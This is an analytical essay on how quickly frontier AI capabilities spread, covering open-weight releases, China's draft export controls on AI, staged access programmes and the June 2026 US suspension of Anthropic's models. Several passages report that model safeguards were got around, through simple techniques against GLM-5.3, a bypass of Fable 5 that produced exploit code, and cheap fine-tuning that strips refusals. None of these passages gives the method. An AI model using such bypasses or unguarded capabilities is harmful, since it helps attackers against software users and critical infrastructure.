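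The same lag also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. AISI measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that a model can finish with 80% reliability, based on how long they take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. If the length doubles every *d* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long. The last two rows of the table use hypothetical rates for a takeoff.

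| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a 4-month lag | Leader's advantage with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 11 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times |

Most followers have so far been able to tolerate a four-month lag. But at the rate in the last row, the leader could give its model a four-month project when the follower's model could manage about a week of work.

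The lag might not stay fixed, though. The cost model of Pilz and colleagues implies that if a follower is behind only because it has less compute, and better methods reach everyone equally, faster progress shortens the lag and leaves the relative gap about the same. The table applies if progress speeds up mainly because the leader uses its best unreleased model for research, since followers don't get that help. Whether such a lead would then compound is a separate question.

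### The argument for adaptation buffers

A delay in the spread of a dangerous capability gives everyone else time to prepare. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this period an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It runs from a capability's first appearance to its wide availability. Toner's argument goes roughly like this:

1. A dangerous capability appears first in a few very expensive models, so society gets some warning.
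2. The cost of reproducing it then falls, and sooner or later many people can.
3. Preventing that permanently would require controls on more and more people and ever more ordinary computers, which would be both impractical and authoritarian.
4. Society can do enough during the buffer to make the capability much less dangerous once it spreads.

So governments should put most of their effort into using the buffer, and not into trying to stop proliferation altogether.

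The evidence for the first two premises is fairly good. In AISI's tests since 2023, the most capable models have always been closed, and open-weight models have followed within months. But the warning only works if the leader tells somebody. If a company privately used a dangerous model for half of the buffer, everyone else would have only half of it left.

Opponents could accept the third premise and still want controls, because restrictions that can't hold for twenty years might hold for one, and an extra year of preparation could be worth a lot. Toner's view is compatible with limits on chips or weights that merely buy time, though she disagrees with people who think the limits can last.

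I would base most of the argument on the fourth premise, but it varies too much from one capability to the next.

Software companies can repair a flaw in days, while a country might need years to build enough vaccine factories to feel safe from engineered viruses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, divides preparation into measures that make harmful use less likely, measures that stop an attempt from doing damage, and measures that limit the consequences of damage. Society has to assess the risk, choose a response and put it in place, then start again when capabilities change. The delay before followers catch up is long enough only if society can complete that cycle in time.

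### From Mythos to GLM-5.3

Two announcements in 2026 provided a test of how far behind the followers are. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from commercial release. Selected defenders got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Z.ai (Zhipu AI) announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, at first for selected security partners, and the weights were public before the end of the month.

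On 29 September, Anthropic's researchers concluded that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 was also good at building complete attacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, because it competes with Z.ai and had its own decision to defend. But by their account, the buffer lasted less than five months, counting to the release of the weights.

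Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months doesn't contradict that, because the two measure different things. Fasano and colleagues asked whether an open-weight model had the same kind of ability, while Epoch AI asked which older models had the same score. According to Mantell and Stewart, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, so GLM-5.3 did not match it on this measure. Epoch AI also counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 was about two months old. Counting from August gives a lag of roughly four to six months, similar to AISI's range.

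In Z.ai's own results, the size of the lag depends heavily on the task. On a test of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, so the lag would seem to have disappeared to someone who cared only about that task. On a test of building working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% against Mythos 5's 78.0%, and in a six-hour trial it completed 130 tasks to Mythos 5's 247, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

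Kimi K3.1 Pro was a closer match. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level on AISI's new simulated networks. The Kimi weights date from November, about five months after Mythos 5 in June. If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, about seven months passed between Mythos Preview, the first model at roughly that level, and one that anybody could download.

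### What defenders did with the time

Defenders used the delay mostly to look for flaws. The Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 came out. This was a substantial head start, because without the delay attackers could have been searching the same code with the same kind of tool. Z.ai also contributed a public ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects.

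Finding a flaw protects users only once they have installed the fix, and publishing the fix can put them at greater risk until then. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could work out flaws in Firefox from fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. So some of the fixes that defenders publish during the buffer can help attackers when it ends, unless updates reach users much faster.

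Some people called a rush of critical disclosures in October "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Lambert also thought that the system seemed to be working despite the strain on emergency responders, because more people and money were going into repairs. A surge of disclosures is hard to interpret, since it could come from defenders clearing a backlog or from attackers forcing them to disclose.

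Attackers may not have been waiting for these models. As of mid-September, Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, saw no increase in the use of previously unknown flaws. Ordinary criminals could still make a living from years-old flaws that victims had never fixed. If that is right, the organisations most at risk are the ones that don't install updates, and giving the best-equipped companies a few more months to search for flaws does little for those organisations.

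The Glasswing case supports the view that a buffer exists and that defenders can do useful work in it, but gives much less support to the premise that they can do enough. Glasswing found flaws about as well as one could reasonably hope, but the slowest step was getting repairs onto other people's computers, and five to seven months is not long for that. Software is also an unusually easy case, because the same repair works everywhere and costs almost nothing to copy.

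### Spending a lead on safety

A leading developer can also use its lead to prepare. If it is four months ahead, it can in principle spend up to four months testing a model, securing its weights or fixing its behaviour without falling behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a version of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, since an undetected fault in the first could affect its successor.

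A company that delays a release on its own falls behind if the delay is longer than its lead over its nearest competitor, which is much shorter than its lead over open-weight models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October, tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index about six weeks after Fable 5.1 came out. If Anthropic had voluntarily waited 90 days to release Fable 5.1, it would have fallen behind. If a law made every American developer wait, the relevant lead would be the one over developers outside the law.

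If the lead is three months, as in Raschka's figures, one 90-day wait would use up nearly all of it. If it is eight to ten months, as in the private tests, the same wait would use up about a third. The followers might also slow down somewhat, since they learn from the leader's models. But each much stronger model would require another wait, so the leader would need to regain its lead between waits.

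Anthropic has started on a smaller scale. Amodei announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors haven't stopped.

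The delay therefore does almost nothing to slow AI down, but it may give safety work more time with little sacrifice, provided that people at Anthropic actually do six weeks of useful work that they would otherwise have skipped. The delay could be worth more during a takeoff, when AI systems might do months of human-equivalent safety research in a few weeks. But a developer would have to assign scarce compute to that research just when it was most tempted to use it to build the next model.

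## Why developers release open weights, and why governments have begun to restrict them

A developer can pause, test or withhold a model only while it controls the weights. Publishing the weights permanently gives up that control, yet several developers publish the weights of their best models. Until recently, governments mostly allowed this. In October 2026 China, where most of the strongest open-weight models come from, proposed export licences for some of these models.

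### Why nobody can take a release back

When a developer puts weights on a public site such as Hugging Face, the main library of open models, anyone can download them. The developer can delete the page later, but it can't find or erase all the copies. A company that hosts a model and sells access to it, however, can switch it off for everyone on the same day.

People also modify the models they download. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, produces a derivative with its own weights and usually its own name. Alibaba's Qwen models had over 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. A digital fingerprint can identify an exact copy of a file, but fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the fingerprint.

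The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment. Congress funded a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" that equipment. Inspectors can find a radio on a tower, but a company may not know that a product it bought contains a derivative of a Chinese model, and replacing one can take months of work.

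Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse to help with attacks, but further training can undo this, and the committees estimate that the compute would cost a few thousand dollars. Hosted providers can also filter requests outside the model and close accounts, but a developer can't impose these defences on people who run their own copy. If the developer later fixes a dangerous fault in a new version, an attacker can keep using the old one.

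The committees cite breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese security-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. This is decent evidence that attackers use open weights, but it doesn't show that the attacker would have failed without them.

A released model loses some of its power with age. A model that finds flaws in today's software will find fewer after people have fixed them, but instructions for making a pathogen would stay dangerous for much longer.

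### Why a company gives its best model away

The leading American developers mostly keep their weights private. Luong attributes this to the advantage they get from training know-how, infrastructure and data, which they guard as trade secrets. Their customers pay for something that isn't available elsewhere. A company whose model is a few months behind has much less to protect, and by releasing its weights it may gain more from users than it loses in licence fees.

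The clearest gain from releasing open weights is winning customers from the leader. If anyone can host a model, competition between hosts pushes its price towards the cost of the compute needed to run it. In January 2026, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index that Luong used. A leader that has to recover the cost of a huge training run can't easily match the lower price.

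The developer can still earn money from related products. It can sell hosted access to customers who don't want to run their own machines, and support or custom versions to those who do. A chip maker gains whenever a free model leads someone to buy chips. Amazon, which released the strongest American open-weight model, also rents out computers, so it can profit from a model it gives away.

Open release also attracts outside developers, who write tools for the model, adapt it to other languages and find its faults, usually without pay. The company may also find it easier to hire researchers who already know its models. Widely copied designs can become industry standards. Luong credits DeepSeek's R1 with popularising large "mixture-of-experts" designs among open frontier models. These designs use only the most relevant parameters for each piece of text.

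These motives depend on a developer being behind. As a follower gets closer to the leader, customers become willing to pay for its model, so it loses more revenue by giving the weights away. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee report that new licences for Chinese models already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Some developers, such as Baidu with ERNIE 5.0, never released the weights of their largest models. The first company to reach AGI would have the weakest commercial reasons to publish it, but the third might have quite strong ones.

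### China's two loops

Chinese developers have released so many models partly because the state encourages it. Luong describes two feedback loops behind the strategy. In the digital loop, cheap open models attract users around the world, outside developers improve the models, and the improvements attract more users. In the physical loop, Chinese factories, logistics networks and robots use the same models and generate data about physical work, which developers use to make models that suit industry better. China's government has classed data as a factor of production and lets companies record it as an asset on their balance sheets.

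Luong thinks the physical loop matters because American export controls barely affect it. The controls restrict the chips used to train frontier models, but a factory can run an efficient open model on much less compute and still collect data that no American company has. If Luong is right, the United States could stay ahead on benchmarks while losing ground in robotics and manufacturing.

Open weights appeal to Chinese companies partly because they have less money to spend on compute. A company that can't afford enough data centres to serve the world can publish its weights and let foreigners supply the chips. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made at least $350 billion of capital investments in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion by China's major cloud providers, according to Bloomberg Intelligence estimates cited by Luong. Bank of America's estimate for China was $98 billion. Luong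 leaves open whether China's approach is a preference or an adaptation to scarcity.

I find the two loops less tightly connected than Luong's paper suggests. Someone who runs Qwen on a private server sends no usage data back to Alibaba, so the digital loop works mainly through published derivatives and research. American competitors can also use those. The physical loop doesn't need foreign users. Chinese developers could license their best models to Chinese factories, keep the weights from everyone else and still collect the industrial data. So the strategy gives Beijing a strong reason to spread AI at home, but a weaker one to keep giving away the best models abroad.

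### The American argument over Chinese models

The two House committees reported in November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, that American firms, from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies, are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. The committees describe open release as a plan to create dependence. State investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute help developers bear heavy losses, and China's State Council has called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a Chinese state academy wrote of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

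This is a political document. In the foreword, the committee chairmen write that Beijing "is using stolen intelligence to close the gap", which takes one side in the unsettled dispute over how much distillation explains. The committees got documents and briefings from only three named companies, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (which makes the coding tool Cursor). This evidence can show how a company chooses a model, but not how many companies choose a Chinese one, and the committees say that much of the use is hard to track. Their evidence on motives is better because it includes published Chinese policy and licence terms that anyone can check.

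There are also good arguments against restricting these models. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers needn't send its data to China, and no government can switch the model off. The company can also test the model for as long as it likes before using it. If American firms had to stop using these models, they would pay more, while their competitors abroad would not. The committees concede part of this when they say that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers want, and their first group of recommendations is about building one.

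The dependence is also weaker than the comparison with Huawei implies. If the next Kimi model has a new licence, customers who downloaded the current one still have it. They depend on the developer only for future versions. That matters less while several companies release comparable models, but more if AI improves so quickly that a year-old model is useless. The risk of hidden behaviour is harder to dismiss. The committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave, and buyers can't yet work out everything a model might do by inspecting its weights.

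### Beijing reconsiders

Observers had predicted since early 2025 that China would eventually close its models, but for a year and a half it did not. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must encourage open source and openness. Webster (2026) disagreed with people who thought this settled the matter. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* pointed out that Xi turned next to security and control, and concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness with control.

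Chinese officials were already discussing limits. The Financial Times reported in July that the Ministry of Commerce was consulting major AI and chip companies, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). Reuters reported the same month that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

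The takeover of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, had shown them another way technology could leave China. Manus developed its product in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. Meta then agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China's planning agency prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. 荣智慧 (2026), writing in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, sees the case as an important reason for the new controls.

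On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of controlled technologies. It adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Companies would be unable to export technologies in the prohibited class and would need a licence to export those in the restricted class. The consultation ran until 15 November.

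The prohibited class includes large models trained on China's "core data" and used to provide services, according to the ministry's answers to journalists, reproduced in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). It also includes AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and high-performance agents built for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The restricted class includes AI-assisted searching for software flaws and, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), certain designs for AI chips.

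By 荣智慧's account, the core technology of a large model is restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability ranks in the world's top ten.

Agents have separate thresholds, such as breaking a job into at least 20 steps or coordinating at least 60 agents at once, with minimum levels of accuracy.

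The first two thresholds are high by the standards of 2025. Luong lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the largest Chinese model with public figures that year, with 1 trillion parameters and 1.5 × 10^25 operations used in training. Reaching the compute threshold would have taken nearly seven times as many operations. By October 2026, 荣智慧 could name three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0.

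The ranking condition works differently because it depends on how a model compares with others. A small but excellent model would meet it, then stop meeting it once ten better models existed. The ministry also promises to remove outdated technology from the catalogue. Since the restriction can lapse as a model falls behind, this kind of control mostly delays the spread of a given capability. It would do little about a capability that remains dangerous after better models exist.

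### What the draft would still allow

The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A spokesperson applied it to several cases, which 谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* for the state news agency Xinhua. For technologies in the restricted class, the result is roughly this:

| How a model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
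|---|---|
| Hosted access through an app, website or programming interface | No export licence |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Other local installation abroad of a restricted model | Export licence |
| Lightweight version running on a user's device | No export licence |

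So a Chinese company might have to apply for permission to install a restricted model at one foreign bank, but could publish the same model to the whole world with an automatic licence. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Caixin (财新网), confirms that future open releases qualify for the automatic licence. These rules would be backwards if their only aim were to stop dangerous models from spreading. They make more sense as a compromise that protects the open-source strategy while giving officials a record of each release and a procedure they could later tighten.

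In June 2026, Washington ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners off two hosted models. Beijing's draft, by contrast, would regulate the transfer of the technology behind a hosted model but not foreigners' access to the service. A Chinese developer could therefore stop publishing weights and still sell access to foreigners, provided it had the chips to serve them.

One part of the policy is already in force. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register with the ministry before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreign owner take control of the company that has it. They must name the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) describes registration as a temporary requirement until the revised catalogue takes effect. The draft's new bans and licence requirements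 don't bind exporters before then.

The ministry justifies the controls partly by the risk that non-state groups could get AI and use it to attack critical systems. It also says it wants to work with other countries against the proliferation of AI and the loss of control over it. But it promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China promotes. A licensing system lets Beijing reward some countries with access, which it can't do if anybody can download the weights.

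### Will the best Chinese models close?

Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, argued on 1 October that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. The draft appeared two weeks later and at first seems to confirm this. A column in The Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), is more cautious, arguing that Beijing isn't shutting off the supply now but has made clear that it could.

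Events in the first few weeks support the cautious reading. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model that reached Claude Mythos 5's level on simulated networks, 19 days after the registration duty began. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was already over the draft's parameter threshold. If Beijing had wanted to stop a powerful release, this one would have been an obvious candidate. It may have been too late to stop, or officials may not have wanted to act before the consultation ended.

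Fedasiuk's forecast could still prove right over a longer period, because Chinese companies would like to charge more for better models and officials have reason to worry that someone might use a Chinese model to attack Chinese networks. The wording on software flaws might matter as much as the size thresholds. If officials decide that a general model with GLM-5.3's hacking skills counts as restricted technology for finding flaws, its successors will need licences whatever their size. If they apply the wording only to specialised tools, it will mostly not cover the general models' most worrying ability.

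The shortage of chips, however, gives Chinese companies a reason to keep releasing open weights. A closed model earns foreign revenue mainly through hosted access, which requires more data centres than these companies have. New American limits on their use of overseas chips make hosting harder still. As long as the shortage lasts, open release may be the only way for some of these companies to reach many foreign users. They could plausibly hold back the largest model for a few months and then publish it, or publish a smaller version, so that open weights continue but with a longer lag.

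That would hurt the foreign start-ups and research institutions that, according to The Straits Times, rely on Chinese models as an alternative to Silicon Valley. They could keep the models they had already downloaded, but a takeoff would quickly make those obsolete. A country that had planned around free Chinese AGI might find that the free releases ended with the model before AGI.

### Where a law can still reach

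*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes the central legal point that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls work only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is an input so scarce and concentrated that whoever controls it can deny the capability to others, and published weights are neither scarce nor concentrated.

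Governments can intervene at several points before a model's weights are published. They can restrict chip sales and data centre rentals, and act against the fake accounts that followers use for distillation. When a company has finished a model, the weights are still on computers it controls, and its managers can be fined or prosecuted if they export them without a licence. The last point is the decision to publish, which only the government of the developer's home country can forbid. The US government, for example, can make it harder for the Chinese company Moonshot to train a model, but can't order it not to release one.

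Once a model is published, the law can reach only some of the people who handle it. A government can order a library such as Hugging Face to take down the model's page, forbid cloud companies to host it, or bar its own contractors from using it. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner recommend that Americans at least find out which models are running in their systems. Measures like these would reduce commercial use, and might matter a lot to a business that fears lawsuits. But they would do very little to stop a criminal with a private copy, and the security argument is mostly about such users.

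The Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public, and American export rules generally don't cover published technology either. A US rule of January 2025 would have exempted open weights but controlled the weights of the largest closed models, using the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

Effective control would also need nearly every capable developer to hold back, because one release is enough to defeat it. Suppose six companies can build a dangerous model and each has a 90% chance of withholding the weights. If they decide independently, the chance that all six withhold them is 0.9^6, or about 53%. A law that binds all six could do much better, but only if they are all in one country or their governments agree. The United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents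 in September 2026, according to AsiaOne, but that is far short of a common rule on weights.

Even a government with full authority over a developer has to decide whether to allow an open release before anyone knows what the public will do with the model. Anthropic's assessment of GLM-5.3 came roughly a month after Z.ai released the weights. A regulator could have run its own tests during the two weeks or so when only Z.ai's security partners had the model. Under Beijing's draft, an open release gets a licence almost as soon as the company files for it, so officials would have to slow that procedure down to have time for tests.

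## Who may use the strongest models and buy the chips

A developer or a government can limit the spread of AGI by denying people the use of a model or the compute to train and run their own. Denying use takes effect within hours if the weights are still private, and it can be reversed just as quickly. Denying compute may take years to have much effect, but it also limits people who already have the weights.

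### Selected users first

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to selected users first and to others later, if at all. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

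On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Most of them run or supply critical infrastructure, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on a typical partner could affect more than 100 million people. That is a reasonable way to choose defenders, but it left only about 200 organisations with access to such tools. Hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need them, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

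A week later Anthropic offered one model as two products. Mythos 5 went to the trusted partners, while Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, was available to anyone. The main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. By October, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access, each with less blocking than ordinary customers got.

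OpenAI limited access to its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-cyber, through a programme called Daybreak. In June it released GPT-5.6, a general model, to a small group of approved organisations first. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, cites reports that the Trump administration had asked for this. Anthropic had made its April decision itself, so the government went from hearing about staged releases to requesting one within three months.

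Anthropic became more cautious in the autumn. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved its monitoring. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei defended the company's record by pointing out that it had held Mythos back for four months and turned away firms controlled from China. Fable 5 came out only two months after the April announcement of Mythos. If Amodei's four months ended with that release, the first two passed before the public knew Mythos existed.

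In December, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld a discovery as well as a model. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They are not publishing their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and people can protect themselves without knowing the weaknesses by switching to newer standards that rely on different mathematics. But the government found out before most users of the same cryptography, so it had more time to prepare, and it could in principle have used the knowledge for attack as well as defence.

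### Leicht's case that access will stay scarce

Leicht's *Cut Off*, which came before most of these events, predicts that most people will soon get the best models late, in limited form, or not at all. Its argument has three premises, and Leicht thinks each makes the others worse.

Developers can't safely give their strongest models to every paying customer, because some customers would use them for attacks and others would distil them, which means training their own models on the outputs. A developer can't recover the cost of its research if a competitor copies the results within six months. So developers will check customers' identities more strictly and give unfamiliar customers less access.

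Fable 5 is a good reason to doubt the first half of this premise. If classifiers can block the dangerous requests, a developer can sell the model to everyone for other uses, and Anthropic says it aims to do this with Mythos-level capabilities. But the autumn pause suggests that classifiers are not yet reliably good enough. Leicht concedes that many employees of the leading developers think better monitoring would solve the problem of distillation. Open-weight models also limit how long a restriction can matter, since one reached roughly Mythos's level within months. The premise therefore supports late access better than permanent exclusion, though during a takeoff a delay might be almost as bad.

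**Scarce compute.** Ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer, but a frontier model uses chips for every answer, and chips serving one customer can't serve another at the same time. Anthropic was so short of compute that it looked for spare capacity in other companies' data centres, including one owned by its competitor xAI.

Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. If an agent doing one person's job read 20 million tokens a day and wrote one million, it would cost $625 a day. That might be cheap compared with an American engineer's salary, but few employers in poorer countries pay a worker close to that much. If the price of the same capability fell fourfold a year, the job would cost $156 a day next year and $39 the year after. Leicht responds that this only makes last year's model cheap. A bank still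 has to pay for the newest model if its attackers use it.

A shortage by itself excludes people by price, not nationality, which weakens this premise. A rich bank in Frankfurt can outbid a start-up in Ohio. Foreigners would lose access because they are foreign only if someone gave Americans priority. Leicht expects pressure for this, on the model of a proposed law that would have given American buyers first refusal on American chips. Building more data centres, one of the remedies Leicht proposes, would ease the shortage.

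Once Washington has a formal role in deciding who gets a model, it may use that role as leverage on other issues. The Trump administration has threatened to withhold intelligence to get its way in trade talks, and Leicht sees no reason it would treat AI differently.

But cutting off foreign customers also hurts the country that does it, because those customers have reason to look for other suppliers and American companies lose the revenue. When the US government cut foreigners off in June 2026, Rozenshtein (2026) argued that month in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, so the government had its own reason to settle quickly. It settled within three weeks. No government has yet openly traded access to a frontier model for a concession on something else, so the third premise is still a forecast.

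### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review, in which developers could give the government up to 30 days with a new model before releasing it. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. Anthropic showed the government Fable 5 before releasing it on 9 June.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

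At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department saying it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere, including in Anthropic's own San Francisco offices. HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) calls the government's decision a misunderstanding. The company argued that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would, as a general standard, stop nearly all new releases by any developer.

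The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic repeated the exercise, every model it tried, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code. If so, a foreign attacker could have gotten anything the order withheld by downloading a free model.

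But Anthropic was judging its own product, and there is a better argument for the government than the one Sacks made. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic had considered the version without safeguards too dangerous for the public. Fable 5's safety therefore depended on its safeguards, and an official who had just seen someone bypass them couldn't know whether the next bypass would be as harmless.

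On 26 June the Commerce Department made an exception for certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the exception covered only Mythos 5. Officials seem to have trusted known users more than they trusted classifiers, since the model with fewer safeguards came back first, to users the government had approved, while the heavily safeguarded one stayed unavailable to the public.

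The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). That is a much broader aim than closing one security hole. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, a share of its compute for testing, and faster warnings about misuse.

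Foreign partners waited longest for access. At the end of June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and was still discussing Glasswing's international members with the government. Hospital suppliers and power companies abroad that had gained access to Anthropic's restricted models at the start of the month could no longer count on it.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

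The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, can send a company a confidential "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that BIS had used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment bound for China. But an order covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

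If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, export law can treat this as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". This rule applies only if the company releases the technology, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees the answer but not the weights.

Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have meant to control. Weights fit the law best, but a control on them would apply only to people who handle the file, mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards. Particular answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might also count, because the law defines technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. That would justify blocking all foreigners only if the filters couldn't stop such answers. The letter covered the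 third and broadest option, any use of the models.

This broadest reading contradicts advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS told companies that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no code or technology. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

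The government's most interesting reply is that access does gradually transfer the technology if a foreign company can use distillation to copy a model's abilities from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing this to ordinary software. The regulations exclude the version of a program that a computer runs from deemed exports, even though engineers can, with difficulty, use it to reconstruct something like the human-readable source code. It would be odd to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly than a program that someone can take apart in their own time.

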